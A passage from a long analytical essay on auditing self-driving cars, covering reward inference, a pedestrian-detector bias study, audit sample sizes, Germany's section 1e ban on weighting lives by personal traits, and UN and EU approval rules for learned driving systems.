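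That argument concerns human preferences, and we know more about a car than about a person. Engineers chose the car's training data and loss function, so we can dismiss the idea that it is trying to kill people and failing. But a close pass could still result from giving the cyclist's risk little weight or from underestimating that risk, and knowing how engineers trained the policy doesn't settle which.

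### Assumptions and experiments that narrow the answer

An auditor who can choose the scenes learns much more than one who watches ordinary traffic. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an experimenter who can freely change how actions lead to outcomes needs only a small number of experiments to recover an agent's reward as fully as theory allows. A simulator gives an auditor something close to this freedom. The paper also shows that when only a fixed set of environments is available, choosing the most informative one at each step works nearly as well as the best possible plan.

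A policy with some randomness also reveals more than one that always takes the same path in the same scene, because the frequencies of its actions can show how strongly it favours one over another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that usually take the better action but sometimes take a worse one, with a probability that depends on how much worse it is. If such a car swings out in 73 of 100 identical runs, the standard formula implies that swinging out is one unit better, because e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.73. They prove that observing two agents with the same reward fixes that reward up to a constant, provided the agents differ suitably in their environments or in how much they discount later rewards.

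Auditors can also limit what the reward may contain. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for identifying a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. For a car, the features might be each person's risk, the delay and the passengers' comfort, which would leave only a few weights to find. But the auditor has to choose the features, and if the car responds to something else, such as road markings, that effect will distort the estimated weights.

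These methods don't show what the car predicted, so the auditor needs separate evidence of that, such as the collision probabilities that the Munich planner calculates. Without access to the software, the best option may be to test scenes in which the danger is unmistakable, for example with a well-lit cyclist directly ahead and too little room to stop. Reasonable estimates of the danger in such scenes can't differ much, so the choice depends more on the weights. But the policy will hardly ever have met these dilemmas in training, so its behaviour in them may not reflect how it treats cyclists in ordinary traffic.

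### Eight pedestrian detectors

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, audited perception instead of planning. They tested eight published detectors, networks that draw boxes around people in an image. Four detect many kinds of object and four specialise in pedestrians.

The 8,311 images came from three public collections: CityPersons, EuroCity Persons (split into day and night) and the Berkeley driving dataset BDD100k. Two people independently labelled pedestrians as male or female and as child or adult, and a third helped to settle disagreements. This gave 20,115 age labels, only 591 of them for children. Skin tone labels already existed for 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned pedestrians in BDD100k.

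Li and colleagues included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. A detector found a pedestrian if the overlap between its box and the labelled box was more than half of their combined area. The miss rate is the share of pedestrians it failed to find.

In the first version of the study, the average miss rate was 46.57% for children and 26.91% for adults. It was 38.58% for dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.05% for light-skinned ones. King's College London announced both findings in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023).

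Only the age finding held up in the revised study, which by April 2024 had been retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel* and had an abstract that stressed age. The gap between children (43.89%) and adults (23.75%) is now 20.14 percentage points. The average skin tone gap is 0.44 points and is not statistically significant.

The original skin tone gap came almost entirely from two general-purpose detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, with gaps of 30.71 and 28.03 points. The average gap for the other six was about a quarter of a point. In the revision, the specialised detectors' miss rates for children are unchanged, while all four general-purpose detectors miss fewer children. This suggests that the researchers reran or rescored the general-purpose detectors, and that the large skin tone gap came from how they had originally run or scored them.

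The age gap is much more robust. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults in both versions, and the gap barely changed when the researchers randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from the sample.

The closest later study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians, but it compared poses rather than ages or skin tones, so it is not a replication. Detectors were more likely to miss people who were seen from the side, had straight arms or had their legs together. The side view is the most worrying because drivers typically see people crossing the road from the side.

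### Unequal risk without unequal weights

A pedestrian detector doesn't choose between people, and its output doesn't rate the importance of a child's safety. Li and colleagues attribute detectors' higher miss rate for children mainly to size. Children take up less of the image, and the pedestrians that detectors missed also tended to have smaller bounding boxes. Comparing children and adults with boxes of the same height would test this explanation better. Khoshkdahan and colleagues made a similar check for pose by repeating their analysis on larger pedestrians only.

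People whom a car detects less reliably can face more risk even if the planner treats everyone alike. Suppose the car in the cyclist example gives everyone's risk the same weight. It swings out if it detects the cyclist, leaving them with a risk of 0.0004, and keeps its lane if it doesn't, leaving them with a risk of 0.0016. With the revised miss rates for adults and children, an adult cyclist would face an average risk of about 0.00069 and a child about 0.00093, which is 35% more.

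This car's planner gives everyone a weight w of 1, but an auditor who saw the car swing out less often for children might infer a lower w for them. Because the weights are equal, a law like Germany's, which forbids weighing people by personal traits, wouldn't obviously apply to this difference in behaviour.

The detectors each received a single image, so the 35% isn't an estimate for real cars. A car gets many images a second as it approaches a child, and some cars also use radar and lidar. A car that fails to detect a child at 40 metres may easily do so at 25. But it has then lost 15 metres in which it could have slowed down, so late detection can raise a child's risk even if the car eventually detects every child.

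### How many trials an audit needs

Small differences take an enormous number of trials to detect. For two groups of equal size with rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number needed in each group is

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The next table applies the formula to the detectors' age gap and to three smaller differences, using illustrative base rates.

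| Difference | Trials needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Detectors miss 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults | 83 |
| Detectors miss 25.44% of one group and 25.00% of another | about 153,000 |
| A car stops for 95% of one group and 94% of another | about 8,100 |
| A car hits a cyclist in 0.20% of passes on one setting and 0.19% on another | about 3 million |

Li and colleagues' data included more than enough children to detect the age gap. But with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, they could reliably detect a skin tone gap in a single detector only if it was about five points or more. The revised result is therefore strong evidence against a 30-point gap but weak evidence against a two-point gap.

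A small sample can also make a bias seem to disappear. In rainy weather, three of the four specialised detectors no longer showed a significant age gap, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias. But the average gap across all eight detectors hardly changed, from 21.28 points in dry weather to 21.57 in rain. PRNet was one of the three, yet its gap grew from 20.39 to 21.68 points. The miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that those images included only about 20 children.

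Khoshkdahan and colleagues point out that trivial differences become statistically significant in samples of more than 100,000 pedestrians, so an audit should report the size of each difference as well as its statistical significance.

Editing the same scene in two ways requires far fewer scenes than comparing separate groups, because the street, weather and traffic stay the same. Suppose a car stops for the first person but not the second in 1.4% of pairs, and for the second but not the first in 0.4%. The difference is again one percentage point, but the auditor needs about 1,400 pairs to detect it, instead of 8,100 scenes for each group.

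Even so, the questions closest to ethics take the most data to answer. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, 14 frames were enough to show that lighting moved each policy's path more than the pedestrian did. Determining whether a pedestrian's presence made the plan safer would have taken between 57 and 1,326 frames for most of the policies. Few scenes call for a reaction; at the recorded speeds, only 53 of the 1,476 combinations of policy and scene did.

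### Edited streets and real ones

A simulator can produce as many dangerous scenes as an auditor wants, but a policy trained on real video may respond differently to artificial images. SimLingo learned in simulation but was audited on real photographs, which may partly explain its poor result. Edited photographs look more realistic, but the editing can leave traces that affect the policy's response. When *Beyond the Leaderboard* pasted patches of filled-in background onto empty road, the planned paths moved 5% to 17% as much as they did when a pedestrian was removed.

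An edited scene also has no record of what a good driver would have done in it. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) therefore constructs a reference trajectory for each edited scene and checks it for problems such as near-collisions. Of 1,177 candidates, 177 failed at least one check. The other 1,000 are physically plausible, but no human drove them, so an auditor who uses them as a standard relies partly on the judgment of whoever designed the program that built them.

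Results from one city may not hold in another either. *Beyond the Leaderboard* made seven predictions from 88 frames recorded in Boston before analysing 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. Four predictions held. The policies ranked in nearly the same order in both cities by how far they planned to drive, but only 60% of the measured values fell within the ranges expected from Boston. An inferred w is also a measured value, so an auditor who inferred it for a car in Boston would need to measure it again in Singapore.

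## A ban on weighing people by personal traits, and how regulators check learned systems

Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, forbids driverless cars from weighing human lives by personal traits such as age. A regulator can read a written cost function to check whether it follows this rule. An end-to-end network has no comparable text to read, so approval bodies examine the manufacturer's evidence and procedures instead.

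### What the German rule covers

The German federal government's bill behind section 1e, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was meant to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular service. Section 1e lists the equipment such a vehicle needs, including an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must weigh their importance, ranking human life highest. If the car can't avoid endangering human lives, the system must not provide for any further weighting by personal characteristics. According to a research note by the Bundestag, the German parliament, this equipment is a condition for an operating permit, so a manufacturer has to meet the rule before anyone has been hurt.

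The ban goes back to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a panel that Germany's transport minister appointed. It published 20 rules in June 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in an unavoidable accident. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't.

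Section 1e includes the ban on weighing people by personal traits but no rule about numbers or bystanders. A car that swerves towards one person to spare five therefore doesn't obviously break Section 1e, but it might break the commission's rule against offsetting victims. German lawyers take the question of offsetting seriously because the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground.

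The ban also applies only when danger to life is unavoidable. A car behind a cyclist can usually stay there, so its choice of when to overtake and how much room to leave mostly falls outside the ban. But the Bavarian research institute bidt points out that these routine choices also distribute risk. Section 1e covers them only with a general duty to avoid and reduce harm, which doesn't specify whose harm to prevent first.

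### Checking a written cost function

The Munich planner would be fairly easy to check. Its harm formula leaves out age and gender, and its responsibility term depends on whether someone broke a traffic rule, which is conduct rather than a personal trait.

A reader can also check whether human life ranks highest. Suppose a cost function counts a death as 1 and each euro of property damage as 0.000001. €50,000 of damage that is sure to happen then counts as 0.05, so the car would accept up to a 5% chance of killing someone to avoid it. A regulator who saw those figures could refuse the permit. The manufacturer could fix the problem by ranking life above property, as in a rulebook.

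Age is harder because older people are more likely to die from the same impact. In a hypothetical dilemma, a car can go left, with a 20% chance of hitting an 80-year-old, or right, with a 30% chance of hitting a 30-year-old.

| | Left (80-year-old) | Right (30-year-old) | The car goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same harm for everyone | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | Left |
| Harm estimated by age | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | Right |

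The second row contains a more accurate estimate of harm and no weight for age, but who is put in danger still depends on age. Rule 9 seems to forbid this, since it bars any distinction by age. Section 1e bars only weighting, and a manufacturer could argue that estimating an injury isn't the same as weighting a life. It is legally safer to leave age out, as the Munich group did, but the planner will then underestimate the risk to older people and steer towards them more often than an accurate one would.

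A planner that estimated each pedestrian's weight would take physique, a personal trait, into account, though only slightly. If a 1,600 kg car hits a standing pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the Munich formula gives a speed change of 9.8 metres per second for a 30 kg child and 9.5 for an 80 kg adult, a difference of about 3%.

### A network that has to recognise children

The developer of an end-to-end network can't leave personal traits such as age out of the inputs, because the camera images show grey hair, school bags and wheelchairs. Training could then lead the network to treat people with these traits differently, for instance because the drivers in the recordings yielded less readily to some people than to others.

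Researchers can try to remove such information from a network's internal activity, much as they could remove the risk direction that a probe finds. But a car that couldn't tell a child from an adult would break another German rule. Section 3 of the country's road traffic regulations requires drivers to rule out endangering children, older people and people who need help, by slowing down and being ready to brake. Section 1e itself requires a driverless car to obey the traffic rules.

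The network has to use age when it approaches a kerb where a child is standing, but must ignore age if it later has to choose between endangering the child and endangering someone else. A programmer can write these as separate steps. In a trained network, the same signals may contribute to both decisions, and the second situation is so rare that driving data will hardly contain it. Ordinary training would not teach the network to stop using age in that situation.

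### No weighting by design and none in effect

The German text uses the verb "vorsieht" ("provides for"). The most natural reading is that the ban concerns the system's design. On this reading, a written planner complies if none of its terms refers to a personal trait, even if its detector misses children more often and so puts them at greater risk.

The same reading requires almost nothing of an end-to-end network. Nobody wrote a weight for age, so a manufacturer could declare that the system provides for none. That would be true of every network trained on driving data, including one that had learned a strong bias. For the ban to constrain learned systems, a regulator has to check how the trained network behaves, or whether traits influence its choice internally.

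A behavioural test can use pairs of simulated dilemmas that are identical except for one person's age. If the car chooses the same path in both versions of all n pairs, the true rate p at which age changes the choice could still be above zero. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 pairs without a change, the rate is probably below 1%, and after 3,000 it is probably below 0.1%. These figures hold only for the kind of scene tested, and an auditor would need new pairs for gender, disability and every other trait. Still, the manufacturer would have evidence about the network itself, which a statement about its design can't provide.

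In a 2022 joint report, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed an authorisation process that would require an equality impact assessment as well as a safety case. Applicants would have to consider how the system affects different groups of people, even if no one intended a difference.

### What approval bodies inspect

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules voted for the first international regulation on fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) also describes the rules as adopted, but the binding version, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation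 will count as adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of them do, so the earliest it can become law is the end of January 2027.

The forum approved two texts because countries belong to two treaties. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that the United States, China and others can turn into national law. Both require a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

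Manufacturers have to demonstrate this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It supports each claim with an argument based on evidence. For a car that overtakes cyclists, the top claim might be that cyclists face no unreasonable risk. The argument would divide that risk into hazards, such as a cyclist who swerves around a pothole or one hidden by a parked van. The evidence for each hazard might be several thousand simulated passes, track tests with a dummy, and the safety record of earlier cars on the road.

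Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, describes the other things a regulator can examine. The manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of documented procedures for finding and handling hazards from development to the end of service, with regular internal and independent audits. It tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation, and must show that the simulation is credible. After launch, it must monitor its cars and report dangerous events. Authorities may ask for demonstrations or extra tests.

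The driving requirements are short. The car must not cause a collision, and if it can't avoid one, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance limits and requires no particular technology. The severity requirement doesn't specify whether reducing total harm or the worst individual injury comes first.

At a session of the forum in March 2026, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits learned systems, because a network could pass a fixed list of tests and still fail in scenes that only slightly resemble them. It also means regulators mostly evaluate the manufacturer's reasoning about the car. A manufacturer can include a probe, a concept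 layer or a counterfactual test as evidence, but a safety case can be complete without any of them.

Much then depends on who assesses the safety case. At an earlier session, Switzerland asked whether authorities that only receive another country's approval also need the required expertise. The British representative replied that only authorities that grant approvals need it. A car approved by one country's authority may therefore be driven in other countries where no official has assessed its safety case in detail. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement by the international motoring federation, describes the rules as a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

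### What the car has to record

Regulators also rely on data that the car saves. *Automotive Artificial Intelligence Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (Balcombe, 2023) separates authorising a car's intended behaviour, using tests and simulation, from monitoring its actual behaviour on the road. The slides describe Molly, an imaginary girl hit by a self-driving car while crossing a road alone. If nobody else was there, only the car's records can show whether it detected her, when it registered the danger and what it did next.

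The draft UN rules require a data recorder for safety-related performance. Investigators must be able to read out the data in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret it. That helps with named quantities such as speed or the moment of braking. But if the network has no named quantity for the danger to Molly, the manufacturer has no such value to record.

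After events such as accidents and near misses, Section 1g of the German act requires the keeper of a driverless car to store data including position, speed, acceleration, weather, software version and commands from outside. The required data doesn't include the risk that the software assigned to each person or the paths it rejected. An investigator could reconstruct what the car did in an unavoidable accident, but would need more than the legal minimum to find out whether anyone's age affected the car's choice of path.

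### European approval and the AI Act

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, run between fixed points or park themselves. The manufacturer has to describe the system's functions, outline its software architecture, for instance in a block diagram, and explain the "means by which the realization of ADS [automated driving system] logic is determined". For a rule-based planner, this explanation could lead an official to the rules. For an end-to-end network, an accurate explanation would describe the training data and the loss function, and the block diagram might show the whole network as a single block.

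The EU rules define unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk, for occupants and other road users, that is higher than in a comparable human-driven vehicle. Suppose human drivers on some route injure 10 passengers and 10 cyclists in a year, and an automated fleet would injure 4 passengers and 14 cyclists. The total falls from 20 to 18, so the fleet seems to pass, although it injures 40% more cyclists. A regulator could still object on other grounds, but the definition alone wouldn't require it to.

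The EU has also limited the number of such vehicles. A text reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian service that follows EU legislation, explains the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type and begins to lift it, first for automated valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the approval rules in March. A cap limits how many vehicles an undiscovered fault can affect, which matters more if inspectors can't search the network for faults in advance.

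The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to keep records, allow human oversight and be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. These duties don't apply directly to AI covered by vehicle approval law, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Commission could require readable estimates of the risk to each person, or it could decide that an operating manual and a data recorder provide enough transparency.

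End-to-end systems can reach European roads more easily if a person supervises them. UN Regulation No 171 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver watches, and it makes the driver responsible. Tesla's supervised system is of this general kind. A 2026 European Commission act allows cars with such systems to be approved in unlimited numbers. This avoids the legal problem of opacity, because there's always a person to answer for the driving. But the driver still has to take over from a network whose next mistake they may be unable to predict, as the Tempe operator had to do with much more readable software.

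### The case for requiring inspectable systems

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that regulators shouldn't accept opaque models for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one would do as well (*Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, 2019). Sanchi, in a 2026 article in *AI and Society*, also says that systems in high-stakes use should be inspectable.

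She argues that an explanation produced by a second model can't be perfectly faithful to the original. If it were, it would compute the same thing, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the person relying on it doesn't know when. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. Her best-known example is a three-part rule based on age, sex and earlier offences, which predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts. Companies have little reason to look for such models, because they can't charge much for such a simple rule.

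This argument is strong for driving because officials could use what it would require. If the danger to each person is a named quantity in the calculation, a regulator can check compliance with section 1e by reading the calculation, and an investigator can check it again after a crash. Buijsman (2026) takes a similar position, as the title *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* indicates.

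A driving network is much harder to make interpretable than Rudin's simplest examples, because it starts from millions of camera pixels rather than a few meaningful columns of court records. Motional's concept layer partly supports her case, because adding it barely changed how the planner drove, but its concept values were too unreliable to make the system truly inspectable. Rudin proposes banning a black box where an equally good interpretable model exists. Nobody has shown that a fully inspectable planner can match the best learned ones on busy streets, so for now her ban would take few black boxes off the road.

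### The case for measuring safety

The opposing view has its best precedent in medicine. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Evidence that it did work justified prescribing it, and a theory of the mechanism would have been a poor substitute for a trial. On this view, a regulator who delays a safer car by insisting on an explanation allows deaths that the car would have prevented.

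Researchers at Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. In 2025 they reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the estimates for human drivers require many assumptions. But these results directly measure how risk is distributed among road users, which nobody has done by inspecting Waymo's network. If the figures are right, pedestrians and cyclists are much safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers, whatever weights the network contains.

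Deaths are harder to measure because they are rare. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills people no more often than American drivers do. The calculation is the same as for the paired dilemmas, with 3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Cyclists make up roughly one in forty American road deaths, so showing the same for cyclist deaths alone would take about 11 billion miles. If the software were updated in the meantime, the earlier miles might no longer count.

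The problem is worse for section 1e, because unavoidable choices between two people's lives are so rare that no fleet will ever produce a useful rate. The German rule protects people's equal standing as well as their survival, so a fleet can break it by treating some lives as worth less, even with an excellent safety record. Someone who trusts only service records would have to say that the rule doesn't matter much because the situation hardly occurs, which is reasonable if the only concern is the number of victims.

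### Whether human drivers are easier to inspect

People who favour measured safety often add that nobody inspects a human driver's brain before issuing a licence. An examiner watches the candidate for less than an hour and never asks how they would weigh a child against a pensioner. A driver can explain their actions after a crash, but the explanation may be wrong. The operator in Tempe, for example, told investigators she had been watching the system's display, while records showed a television programme was streaming on her phone.

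People can also be honestly mistaken about their reasons for acting. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the switch, and many gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected. A driver who says "I slowed down because of the cyclist" may be constructing a plausible explanation, much like a driving model that writes the same sentence.

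A network is easier to examine than a human driver in one respect, because engineers can replay a scene to it with a cyclist removed and see whether its decision changes. However, driving examiners know a lot about human candidates without testing it. Someone who can drive around a town for forty minutes will also recognise a child in a dinosaur costume as a child, but a network that passes the same test may not. A regulator therefore needs more evidence about the network to be equally confident in it.

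Besides finding the cause, questioning a driver helps establish whether the driver was at fault and should be punished, and the prospect of punishment gives other drivers a reason to be careful. The Tempe operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber. In Germany, victims can still get compensation without anyone explaining the software, because the law makes a vehicle's keeper liable even when nobody was at fault. But an insurer's payment doesn't give an engineer the same personal reason to look for faults before a crash as the prospect of punishment would.

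The difference in scale matters most. bidt notes that "automated morality" spreads faster than the habits of individual drivers, because similarly programmed cars make the same choice everywhere. Suppose a network passes cyclists slightly too closely and causes one extra collision per million passes. A driver with the same habit who passes ten cyclists a day would cause an extra collision about once in 270 years. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each pass 50 a day would cause about one a week. Among 3,000 human drivers, some would pass too closely and others would leave more room than they need, but every car in the fleet errs in the same direction.

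A company can also correct its whole fleet within days, which nobody can do with human drivers, but it has to know about the fault first. An unfair bias that adds one collision a week, spread over several cities, could go unnoticed for a long time unless someone counted victims by group. The comparison with humans therefore supports stricter monitoring of learned driving policies, even if it doesn't support a demand for explanations.

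### A learned driver inside written limits

A compromise would leave ordinary driving to a network but limit it with rules that people can read. Lui Sha described the general design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the system. A monitor switches to a simple controller that engineers can verify before the system leaves the range from which the simple controller can recover. Waymo's separate check on each trajectory and Motional's rule-based backup are similar designs.

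German traffic law requires drivers overtaking a cyclist to leave at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. A filter could enforce this limit by deleting every planned path that comes closer, however highly the network ranks it, and anyone could read the filter. It would apply the same minimum to a child, a pensioner and a courier, if the car detected them. But the network could still leave some cyclists 1.5 metres and others 2.5.

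Some of the support for written limits comes from people and companies with a commercial interest in them. Horrocks (2026), in *Self-driving cars aren’t the challenge*, says the difficulty is proving how the cars think. He co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, whose software draws conclusions from written rules, so he would benefit if regulators required that kind of reasoning. Mobileye, which proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a formal limit, sells driving systems to carmakers. Wayve, by contrast, licenses an end-to-end driving system to carmakers and argues that hand-written rules can't cover the variety of real streets. It has more to gain from limits on what the car does than from requirements on how its software works, so the UN rules, which Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* describes as technology-neutral, suit it well.

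Limits on behaviour don't settle cases where every available path breaks one of them. If the car can't leave 1.5 metres for the cyclist without entering the path of an oncoming motorcycle, the filter rejects every path and something else has to choose. This is close to the situation that section 1e describes. A manufacturer could leave the choice to a small hand-written planner that receives positions, speeds and types of road user but no camera images, so it can't weigh anyone by age or gender. An official could then check compliance by reading a few lines of code, even though a network had driven the car until then.

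The network would still influence who ends up in such situations. If it approaches older cyclists faster, perhaps because drivers in its training data did, the written planner will handle more cases of unavoidable harm that involve older cyclists, even though it treats everyone equally in those cases. To detect this difference, a regulator would have to compare the network's speed and distance around different people on uneventful drives, where section 1e's ban on weighting doesn't apply.
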